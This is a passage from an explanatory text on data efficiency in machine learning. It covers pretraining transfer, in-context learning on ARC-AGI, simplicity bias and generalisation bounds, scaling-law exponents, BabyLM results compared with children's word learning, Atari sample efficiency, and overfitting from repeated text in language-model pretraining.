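In 2021, Danny Hernandez and colleagues fitted a formula for how much code pretraining on ordinary text saves when a language model is fine-tuned on Python. They defined the saving as the additional code a model trained from scratch would need to reach the same loss. When code was scarce, the saving grew only as the 0.18th power of the amount of code used for fine-tuning. Ten times as much code therefore increased the saving by a factor of only 1.5, so the ratio of the saving to the fine-tuning code fell to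 less than a sixth of its earlier value. When code was plentiful, small pretrained models could perform worse than models trained from scratch.

More pretraining data also helps on tasks with few labelled images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each, including tasks that involved medical images, satellite photographs and geometric understanding. The 307-million-parameter transformer averaged 72.7 per cent accuracy after pretraining on 14 million images and 76.3 per cent after pretraining on 303 million.

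Averaging fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network does not cancel the errors they all inherit from it. Pretraining also does not guarantee low variance across random seeds, as the failed fine-tuning runs of BERT-large showed.

### Learning from a few examples in the prompt

A large language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The pretrained model then acts as the learning procedure, and the prompt is its training set. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, measures this kind of learning. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

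*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best models scored 3 per cent on the second version of ARC-AGI in May 2025, and it treats any score below 5 per cent as noise. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that by December 2026 the winner of the annual competition had scored 91.25 per cent on hidden puzzles. Some such systems train on each puzzle's examples as well as learning from the prompt.

CompressARC relies on a general preference for simplicity instead of pretraining. It trains a small network on a single puzzle and favours short descriptions of the grids. ARC Prize reports scores of roughly 20 to 34 per cent on the first version of the benchmark and 4 per cent on the second.

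The third version replaces the grids with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, not even the aim of the game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, defines the score for each completed level as the squared ratio of the human number of actions to the model's, with a cap. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent. The official test also ends a level after five times the human number of actions, so a model cannot succeed by trying everything.

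Scores rose steeply during 2026, but they depend on what information a model retains between moves. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. With a provider adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software compresses long histories. The table gives scores in per cent.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
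| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The March scores are from *ARC-AGI-3*, the July score is from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the September results are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results are from Faisal.

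GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. The weights are the same in both columns, so the gap between them comes from memory. Keeping earlier reasoning and compressing the history had already tripled GPT-5.6's scores, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

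Smaller systems can learn this way too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open-weight model that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The model tested guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions and recorded the confirmed and rejected rules in files. It scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

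These results show that a pretrained model can learn an unfamiliar task from about as much experience as a person needs, but not how much related experience the model already had. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers may have trained models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of generated puzzles similar to those in the first two versions. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used the puzzles' number code for colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. The third version's hidden games are deliberately different from the published ones, which makes training on similar games harder but does not rule it out.

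### Soft preferences and training dynamics

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that exact fitting of noise, double descent and the success of very large models can be explained without a special theory of deep learning. A model can be flexible enough to represent almost anything and still predict well if it has a soft preference for simple solutions. A hard restriction, such as using a small model or a convolutional layer, instead rules some solutions out.

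Wilson's main example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term, so it uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. Across 100 repeated fits, it matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 on three problems, at every training-set size. A similar polynomial of degree 150 could fit pure noise exactly, yet it gave sensible curves for structured data. Ordinary weight decay would not have the same effect, because it penalises all powers equally.

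The argument also has a mathematical form that is much older than deep learning. Before seeing the data, assign each possible prediction rule h a probability P(h), with all the probabilities adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If P assigns higher probabilities to shorter descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the number of bits in the compressed file of the trained network, plus a small correction. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 2,000 bits has a true error at most 12 percentage points above its training error. The formula does not include the number of parameters. Wilson cites a bound of this type that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6 per cent.

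Unlike the capacity measures that Zhang and colleagues ruled out, this bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. A network that has memorised random labels for CIFAR-10 cannot be compressed to much less than the 166,000 bits of information in those labels. The last term is then greater than 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Other researchers think the training process must be part of the explanation. In their view, most solutions that fit the data are bad, but gradient descent with small random batches of examples tends to find the few good ones. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) likewise notes that learning algorithms can have inductive biases separate from those of the model.

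Wilson replies with experiments in which the training algorithm mattered little. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained large ResNets on the full dataset at every step and got nearly the same accuracy as with random batches. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until they found some that fitted the training set, and these networks predicted new cases about as well as trained ones. This suggests that good solutions greatly outnumber bad ones among the weights that fit. Guessing only works for small problems, though, because random weights almost never fit a large training set.

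Two results from earlier sections support the view that the training algorithm matters. In one of the convolutional networks that Nakkiran and colleagues trained, the choice of algorithm decided whether a double-descent peak appeared. Gradient descent also fails to find the parity of a secret subset of 30 bits, although this function has such a short description that the bound would guarantee a low error from a modest number of examples for any network that found it. A preference for simple solutions can explain why a network that has fitted its data predicts well, but explaining which simple solutions the network can reach requires an account of training. Wilson accepts that optimisers can improve predictions, and that researchers are only beginning to understand why larger networks seem to prefer simpler solutions.

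## How error falls as training data grows

Regularisation, averaging and pretraining get better predictions out of a fixed set of examples. The alternative is to collect more examples. A learning curve plots test error against their number, and for deep networks it usually follows the formula

error = E + B × D^(−b)

where D is the number of training examples. E is a floor that more data cannot lower. It contains the noise in the outcomes and, for a network of fixed size, whatever error comes from the network being too small. The rest is reducible error. B sets its scale, and the exponent b determines how fast it falls. Halving it takes 2^(1/b) times as many examples.

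| Exponent b | Data to halve the reducible error | Data to cut it to a tenth | Reduction from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 29% |
| 0.28 | 12 times | 3,700 times | 18% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times | 7% |

In these terms, a data-hungry method is one with a small b. At b = 0.1, a team with a million examples needs about a billion to halve its model's reducible error, and about a trillion to halve it again.

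### Slow learning without variance

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat attributed the need for large training sets to variance. A learning curve cannot confirm this, because it shows total error without separating bias from variance.

Variance alone can fall quickly. In the linear model discussed earlier, with more examples than weights, doubling the data halves the variance that label noise causes at the training inputs, so the exponent b is 1. A much smaller exponent means that the model is growing along with the data or that much of the error is bias.

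A theory that Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 shows how bias can produce a slow curve. Suppose a task consists of many separate facts, and the k-th most common comes up with a probability proportional to 1/k^(1+a). The learner gets a fact right once it has met it a few times, and until then gives a stock wrong answer. After D examples it knows roughly the first K facts, where K grows as D^(1/(1+a)). Its error is the total probability of all the others, which shrinks as K^(−a). Therefore

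b = a/(1 + a)

If a is 1/9, b is 0.1. Most of this error is bias, since learners trained on different samples learn the same common facts and miss the same rare ones. Their answers differ mainly on facts near the borderline between common and rare.

To find out which case applies, researchers have to train the network repeatedly at each of several training-set sizes and measure bias and variance. Yang and colleagues compared two sizes and found that both bias and variance were larger with less data.

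### Measured exponents

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured learning curves for several kinds of task. They trained networks on subsets of a large dataset, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best network size for each subset. This took about 50 years of GPU time. The curves they fitted across network sizes had no minimum error level, so the last column of the table treats all error as reducible.

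| Task | Measure of error | b | Data to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | correct class not among the top five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |
| ImageNet photographs | wrong first guess | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German–English translation | wrong tokens | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | cross-entropy | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
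| Predicting the next word | cross-entropy | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

Theory at the time mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. The two ImageNet rows come from the same networks, so the exponent depends on the error measure as well as the task.

The power law holds only in the middle of the curve. With fewer than about 25 photographs per class, the ImageNet networks did no better than guessing. With much more data, small networks ran out of capacity. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. None of the real tasks reached an error level that a larger network could not improve on.

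Changes of method lowered the curves but hardly changed their slope. Two quite different designs of recurrent network, a type that reads text one word at a time, had the same exponent of 0.066 to within about 1 per cent. Switching to another training algorithm lowered the character model's loss by about 5 per cent. At b = 0.095, getting the same reduction from data alone would take 1.7 times as much text. When the exponent is small, a modest improvement in method can lower the loss as much as a large increase in data.

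Two later laws for transformers guided the training of large language models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported an exponent of 0.095 for data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the results of more than 400 training runs with

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

for N parameters and D training tokens. An exponent of 0.28 looks like much faster learning than 0.095, but the floor can account for most of the gap. Kaplan's formula has no floor. With an unlimited number of parameters, the 2022 formula gives a loss of 2.93 at one billion tokens and 2.34 at ten billion. A power law through those two points, without a floor, has an exponent of 0.098. The teams used different text, so the close agreement is partly luck, but exponents from formulas with and without a floor are clearly not comparable. Hestness and colleagues' translation results show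 a similar effect. For networks of fixed size, fitted with a floor, they found exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 instead of 0.128.

The 2022 numbers also needed correcting. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from one of the published graphs and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Their fit has a floor of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37, so halving the reducible error takes between six and seven times as much data, instead of 12. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the reported model sizes were ambiguous, though this made little difference to the main conclusions. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov criticised several of the earlier fits and reproduced some of the essential results with transformers of only two layers. The fall in loss is well established, but the second decimal place of any exponent is doubtful.

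### Where the exponents come from

Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, explains that the exponent can be no better than about 1/d for a general function of d inputs that does not change too abruptly. Photographs have many thousands of input numbers, so an exponent of 0.3 on them is far better than this limit, and the data must contain structure that the networks use. The theories differ over which structure sets the exponent.

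One group of theories starts from rarity, as Michaud's does. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives a scaling law from this. Zipf's law implies that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. If the information in a text grows in the same way, the loss of a learner with limited data must fall as a power of the amount of data. The derivation explains the shape of the curve but not the values of the exponents, which Dębowski leaves to future work.

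Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do predict values. Their theory is about how far back in the text a model can usefully look:

- The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β).
- A sample of D tokens gives estimates of these correlations with random errors of about D^(−1/2). The model can use a correlation only if it stands out from this noise, so its useful range grows as D^(1/(2β)).
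- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its limit as n^(−γ).

Combining the three gives b = γ/(2β). On TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-written stories, they measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141 ± 0.025. They then trained transformers on increasing amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within their confidence intervals, over most of the range for TinyStories and the whole range for Wikipedia.

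This is the strongest test so far, because nobody adjusted the prediction to fit the learning curve. The test isn't completely independent of neural networks, since the estimate of γ came from trained models, but other kinds of model gave consistent values. The experiments covered ranges of only a few dozen tokens, while current language models read hundreds of thousands at once. If the theory holds, the slow part of the curve is mostly bias, because models trained on different samples of the same size would all miss the same long-range connections. Within the useful range, the models' error fell faster than the overall exponent implies.

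Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers to predict random walks on networks of points and found that the loss followed a power law even when the data contained none. The data still influence the exponent, which shifted steadily when they replaced natural language with text from simpler and simpler language models.

It is also unclear how far a better method could steepen the curve. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods to have worse exponents than transformers. In artificial data with a hierarchical structure, convolutional networks did better than the group's theory allows. In 2022, Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed that discarding the less informative examples, instead of drawing examples at random, can make error fall faster than a power law.

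### Words heard and words read

A child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by the age of three, according to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. Estimates for age 13 range from about 100 million (*Reading Without a Reader*, 2026) to as many as a billion (*Once Upon a Time*, 2025). The 8-billion-parameter language model mentioned earlier trained on 15 trillion tokens, or over 11 trillion words, which is at least 10,000 and perhaps 100,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard.

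The annual BabyLM Challenge tests what a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Its two main tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words. The 2026 round, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The usual grammar test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

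*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the main results. The best model in the survey was GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which trains on both predicting the next word and filling in blanks. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) adds scores from the 2026 round, including those of SubSegGPT, a model that learns how to split words into pieces. The table compares these with Pythia-410m, an ordinary language model with 410 million parameters that *Reading Without a Reader* tested.

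| Learner | Words of training text | Grammar score, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86 |
| GPT-2, the 2026 baseline | 100 million | 75 |
| SubSegGPT | 100 million | 78 |
| Pythia-410m | about 230 billion | 81 |
| Individual adults | – | about 90 |

GPT-BERT matched Pythia-410m with less than a thousandth of the text. The studies did not score their models in exactly the same way, and GPT-BERT read its text many times, but neither difference seems likely to explain so large a gap. Ordinary language models therefore train on much more text than this kind of grammar requires.

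Small models do worse on harder tests. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on sentence types that linguists cite as evidence for innate grammar. Even with 50 million words, it did hardly better than guessing on how to form questions. Children have heard about that many words by around age five, when they process sentences much as adults do.

Models learn about the world even more slowly. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the highest score on a test of everyday knowledge in the 100-million-word track of the 2026 round was 59.5 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts from cameras worn by young children in 20 families. With all 2.8 million tokens, GPT-2 reached 67 per cent on a simple grammar test but stayed at chance on everyday knowledge.

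*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen et al., 2025) reports that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT's average on the language tasks. Some models came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but all scored well below both Llama and people on tests of language understanding.

Children's learning also seems to follow a differently shaped curve. Under the power law, each doubling of data removes the same share of the reducible error. Frank analysed parents' reports of the words used by 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In the fitted model, the odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power κ. If every word heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling the age would double the odds. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than 1,000.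 For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech from conversations with children, κ was about 1.

Part of this acceleration may have little to do with learning from data, because memory and processing speed improve as children grow. The reports also cover words that children say, which depends on their ability to speak. Frank's other explanation is that children learn how to learn, using the words they know to work out new ones. Pretrained language models can do something similar with examples in a prompt. But according to work that Charpentier and colleagues cite, models develop the circuits for this only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is more than a child hears.

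### Hours of play

Video games allow a cleaner comparison, because a person and a program can play the same game and their experience can be measured in hours of play. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a network that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. It trained for 200 million frames on each game, or about 38 days of continuous play. The professional tester used for comparison had practised each game for about two hours. With over 450 times as much play, the network reached at least 75 per cent of the tester's score in 29 games.

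A later benchmark, Atari 100k, gives the program 400,000 frames per game, or just under two hours of play. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which learns to predict the consequences of its moves and uses those predictions to plan. Its median score over 26 games was 109 per cent of the human score. In 2023, Max Schwarzer and colleagues also reached human level, without planning. They used weight decay, periodic resets of some weights and a much larger network, although larger networks had usually done worse with so little data. Both programs started from random weights. On these 26 games, better methods cut the data needed by a factor of about 500. The result does not extend to every Atari game, because the benchmark leaves out games that earlier programs could not learn at all.

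### Unequal starting points

The human tester already had decades of experience with objects, ladders and enemies. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much such experience helps by redrawing a simple game so that its objects no longer looked familiar. People took about two minutes to finish the original and more than 20 minutes to finish the altered version. Prior knowledge therefore explains much of human speed in games, though 20 minutes is still far less than 38 days.

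Evolution also gives children a head start. Defenders of neural networks can count it as pretraining, which makes a child's true training set much larger than the words the child hears. Geman and colleagues would accept the head start but conclude instead that the important structure has to be in place before learning begins. The BabyLM results do not settle the disagreement. Bazin and colleagues argue that small models have not shown that grammar can be learned without innate rules for language, and that the models' failures do not show that such rules are necessary.

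Children also see and touch what people talk about. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) therefore warns against equating a model's tokens with the words a person hears. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues showed that a network trained on 61 hours of video from one child's head camera could learn to match common words with objects. But adding pictures has not yet helped in BabyLM. No entry beat the text-and-image baselines in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 also did worse than the baselines. The organisers suspect that this was partly because of the precomputed image encodings they supplied.

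A third difference is that children choose what to attend to, ask questions and get answers. In 2025, BabyLM introduced a track in which a larger model corrects or scores a small model's writing. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that this was not yet as effective as plain training on natural text. Programs that learn to play Atari games choose their own actions, but the early ones still needed hundreds of times more play than people, so control over experience is not enough by itself to match human learning speed.

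The models have one advantage over children, because since 2025 the rules have let them train on their text up to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers defend this by saying that people can return to an experience in memory. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified treating remembering as equivalent to repeated training. They also found that models trained on speech to children did not consistently outperform models trained on Wikipedia, so the way adults talk to children is unlikely to explain the gap.

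## Overfitting in language models trained on limited text

Most developers of large language models used to train on each text only once, unlike the BabyLM entrants, who made ten passes. Overfitting doesn't show up in a single pass because every batch of text is new to the model. The loss on each batch, measured before the weights change, therefore also estimates the loss on unseen text. Longer training adds new text instead of fitting the old text more closely, so the training loss and test loss fall together.

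Increasing the amount of text along with model size can limit overfitting only while new text is available. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that computing for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3 per cent. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations for N parameters and D tokens, so if N and D grow at the same rate, four times the computing requires twice the text. When text runs short, the extra computing has to go into larger models or more passes through the same text, and overfitting can return.

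### A law in which repetition never hurts

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how well repeated text substitutes for new text. Repeating text a few times did little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a final loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens once.

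Their scaling law assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains, the passes then add up like a geometric series, which has a finite sum. For U different tokens and r repeats after the first pass, the law uses a smooth version of that sum:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−r/R\*))]

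The effective token count replaces D in the single-pass scaling law, and a similar formula discounts parameters beyond what the text can support. The fitted value of R\* was about 15, so four passes count as 3.7 passes of fresh text, 16 passes count as 10.5, and no amount of repetition counts as more than 16.

This law predicts that another pass always lowers the loss a little, but in the experiments too many passes raised it. In models trained for 44 epochs, for example, the loss began to rise partway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that their formula did not cover such cases, and they left most of the overfitted runs out of the fit. No choice of R\* can fix this, because the formula gives a repeated token zero value at worst and so can never predict a higher loss than a single pass would give. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that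 about a quarter of repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

### Unlimited computing and 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues studied how low the loss can go with limited text but unlimited computing. They trained models with between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, at first with the usual weight decay of 0.1. In a model with 300 million parameters, the test loss fell for several epochs and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models hardly helped, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, even with the step size and the number of epochs tuned for each model. The best loss with this recipe was 3.75.

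The 1.4-billion-parameter model had an unusual shape, with only 16 layers against 24 in the 600-million one. But shape was probably not the main problem, because the larger model did better once Kim and colleagues had also tuned the weight decay. The best values were 1.6 for 300 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest models, about 30 times the usual setting. With these values the loss fell steadily with size, and a fitted curve gave

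loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. Each doubling of the model roughly halves its distance from the limit of 3.43. The theory of linear regression predicts the same kind of steady improvement when the penalty on the weights is well chosen, even where an unpenalised model would show double descent.

Averaging three 300-million-parameter models in an ensemble gave a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of ever-increasing size. For an ensemble of ever more models, each using the settings that are best for one model alone, the estimated limit was a loss of 3.34. Kim and colleagues then retuned the models for a large ensemble by doubling the epochs and halving the weight decay, which lowered the estimated limit to 3.27.

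Increasing both the size and the number of models in the ensemble gave an estimated limit of 3.17. By interpolating between results for larger training sets, Kim and colleagues estimated that the original recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. That figure depends on fitting curves to the limits of other curves, and they advise treating the limits as rough estimates. An actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, whose result did not depend on these limits, matched the original recipe trained on 3.75 times as much text.

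Distillation preserved most of the ensemble's gain in a single small model. Eight 300-million-parameter models with a combined loss of 3.32 generated new text, and a fresh model of the same size was trained on a mixture of this text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size, so it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain. Even a single teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student with a loss of about 3.44. This improvement depended on including the original text, without which the student's loss was 4.07, well above its teacher's.

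### Seed variance in an ensemble's gain

The same results reveal how large the seed variance is. The ensemble averages the models' raw scores for each possible next token, which amounts to averaging their log-probabilities, so an infinitely large ensemble is exactly the average predictor in the cross-entropy decomposition. Its members all read the same text and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the text. Therefore

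mean loss of one member = loss of the infinite ensemble + seed variance

The table applies this to the models with 300 million parameters.

| | Settings best for one model | Settings best for a large ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of one member | 3.57 | 3.71 |
| Estimated loss of the infinite ensemble | 3.34 | 3.27 |
| Seed variance | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The retuned members are worse individually because they fit the training text more closely, which nearly doubles their seed variance. Averaging removes that variance, and the remaining error is 0.07 lower than before retuning. The best settings for a single model therefore keep variance down by limiting how much it learns from the text.

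An ensemble of K members should retain about 1/K of the seed variance. For eight retuned members, the predicted loss is 3.27 + 0.44/8 = 3.325, and the measured loss was 3.32. As in the earlier comparisons of seeds, the models differ in their individual predictions but hardly in their total loss, which has a standard deviation of 0.008 for the settings in the first column.

Larger models may not get rid of this variance. In the study's extrapolation, no single model gets below a loss of 3.43, while an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models reaches 3.17. Both limits are uncertain, but they imply that the seed variance of the ensemble's members would be at least 0.26. Neal and colleagues found that seed variance fell steadily as image networks with one hidden layer grew wider, but the language models differ from those networks in many ways, including their depth and the small amount of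 text relative to their size.

The loss that remains in the infinite ensemble comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, bias, and sampling variance, which averaging does not remove because all the members are trained on the same text.

### Laws with an overfitting term

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token at full value and add a separate penalty for repetition:

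loss = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + r)]^β + P × r^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

The first three terms are the single-pass law, and were fitted to runs with one epoch. The penalty was then fitted to runs with up to 16 epochs. With the usual weight decay, the exponent was 1.675 for repeats (δ) and 1.345 for model size (κ), so doubling the number of repeats multiplies the penalty by 3.2, and doubling the model size multiplies it by 2.5.

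Take a model with 250 million parameters that reads 200 million tokens eight times, so r is 7. The fitted constants give

1.838 + 0.656 + 0.578 + 0.135 = 3.207

The terms are, in order, the minimum possible loss, the loss added by a small model, the loss added by too little training, and the overfitting penalty. With 16 passes, the third term falls to 0.430, but the penalty rises to 0.484 and the total loss increases. The table shows predicted losses for other cases. Its first loss column uses the 2023 formula for effective tokens, with R\* refitted to the same experiments.

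| Passes | 250 million parameters, 2023 formula | 250 million parameters, with penalty | 500 million parameters, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.23 |
| 8 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.29 |
| 16 | 3.08 | 3.41 | 4.03 |

The two formulas nearly agree up to four passes, which is why the 2023 law looked sound for moderate repetition. Across all the runs with repeated text, the law with the penalty explained 99 per cent of the variation in loss, while the 2023 law explained 58 per cent. On the runs published by Muennighoff and colleagues, they explained 96 and 87 per cent respectively.

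The two laws also lead to different advice. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended using extra computing for more epochs rather than more parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced this recommendation to the base of the 2023 law, whose constants came from another team's experiments and fitted the 2023 single-pass runs poorly. Refitting the base to those runs reversed the recommendation. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the 2023 law led to a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, and Lovelace and colleagues' law led to one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three. When they trained both, the larger model had the lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss), 17.73 against 19.34.

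Chai and Xiong compared each repeated run with a run of the same length on fresh text. The extra loss depended almost entirely on one quantity:

extra loss = 0.0203 × (rN/U)^1.07

in bits per byte of text. This accounts for some advice that had seemed contradictory. If the amount of text is fixed, a larger model should make fewer passes, and in their experiments the best number fell from about 15 for 127 million parameters to 4 for 2 billion. If the text grows in step with the model, N/U stays the same and the best number of passes barely changes. A second pass was worth almost as much as fresh text, at 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens per repeated token.

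The formula does not account for how the text is repeated. Reading one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repeats across all of training.

Both penalty laws imply that adding compute can eventually make the best available model worse if all of it must go into model size and epochs. The studies differ on where this happens. For 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and about five epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues were still getting better results at 2.2 billion parameters. The teams used different optimisers and text, so the turning point probably depends on the training recipe.

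### Which loss the laws describe

Other laws from 2026 treat overfitting differently, partly because they predict a different loss. Lovelace and colleagues use the loss at the end of training. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, use the lowest test loss reached at any point in the run, as if someone had stopped training at the best moment. Their formula first adds up three difficulties,

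h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/U^δ

where T is the number of tokens read, repeats included. The loss is then E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where L₀ is the loss from uniform guessing. The overfitting term does not contain the number of epochs, so further passes cannot hurt, but a model can still be too large for its text.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, give a law for the loss after tuning the epochs, step size and weight decay for every combination of model and text. The law has no overfitting term and never predicts a higher loss for a larger model. It makes the benefit of additional text depend on model size. The usual single-pass law predicts that going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model, but in their experiments the loss fell more for large models. They fitted the laws to results for up to 300 million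 tokens and predicted the results for 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for their law, 0.031 for the single-pass law and 0.033 for the 2023 law.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) keeps the idea of effective tokens, extends it to paraphrased text, and lets the value of repeats depend on the model and the amount of text. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that versions of this law and of Bryant and Liu's did worse than a penalty law. But Baron's team had built its own law on the penalty law. Bryant and Liu found their formula best in 16 of 18 tests against older laws, and Xu and colleagues also found their own law best. No comparison included all of the new laws, and a law that fits the final loss of a fixed training recipe may not fit the best loss after tuning.

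### Weight decay, masking and changing the settings with scale

The overfitting penalty depends heavily on regularisation. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, the penalty's coefficient in a simpler version of their law fell by about 70 per cent. The stronger setting gave a higher loss after a single epoch, so it helped only when the data were repeated enough. Using the law, they estimated that for 250 million tokens the stronger setting would become better above about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best recommended model had a perplexity of 20.3 with strong weight decay and 23.1 without it.

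Weak regularisation also seems to explain an apparent advantage of masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words instead of predicting the next one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* reported that these models make better use of repeated text. Xu and colleagues reproduced this at 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for an ordinary one. Strong weight decay lowered the losses to 3.48 and 3.42 respectively, removing the large gap. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the order of the second pair means little.

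Masking words in the training text still helped a little on top of strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next word both from the original text and from a copy with random words masked. This lowered the mean loss over five seeds from 3.347 to 3.317 at 1.4 billion parameters, but by only 0.006 at 72 million. They estimated that masking helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. The largest gain on a standard test was ten percentage points on yes-or-no questions, but this is weak evidence because the model trained without masking had scored 45 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

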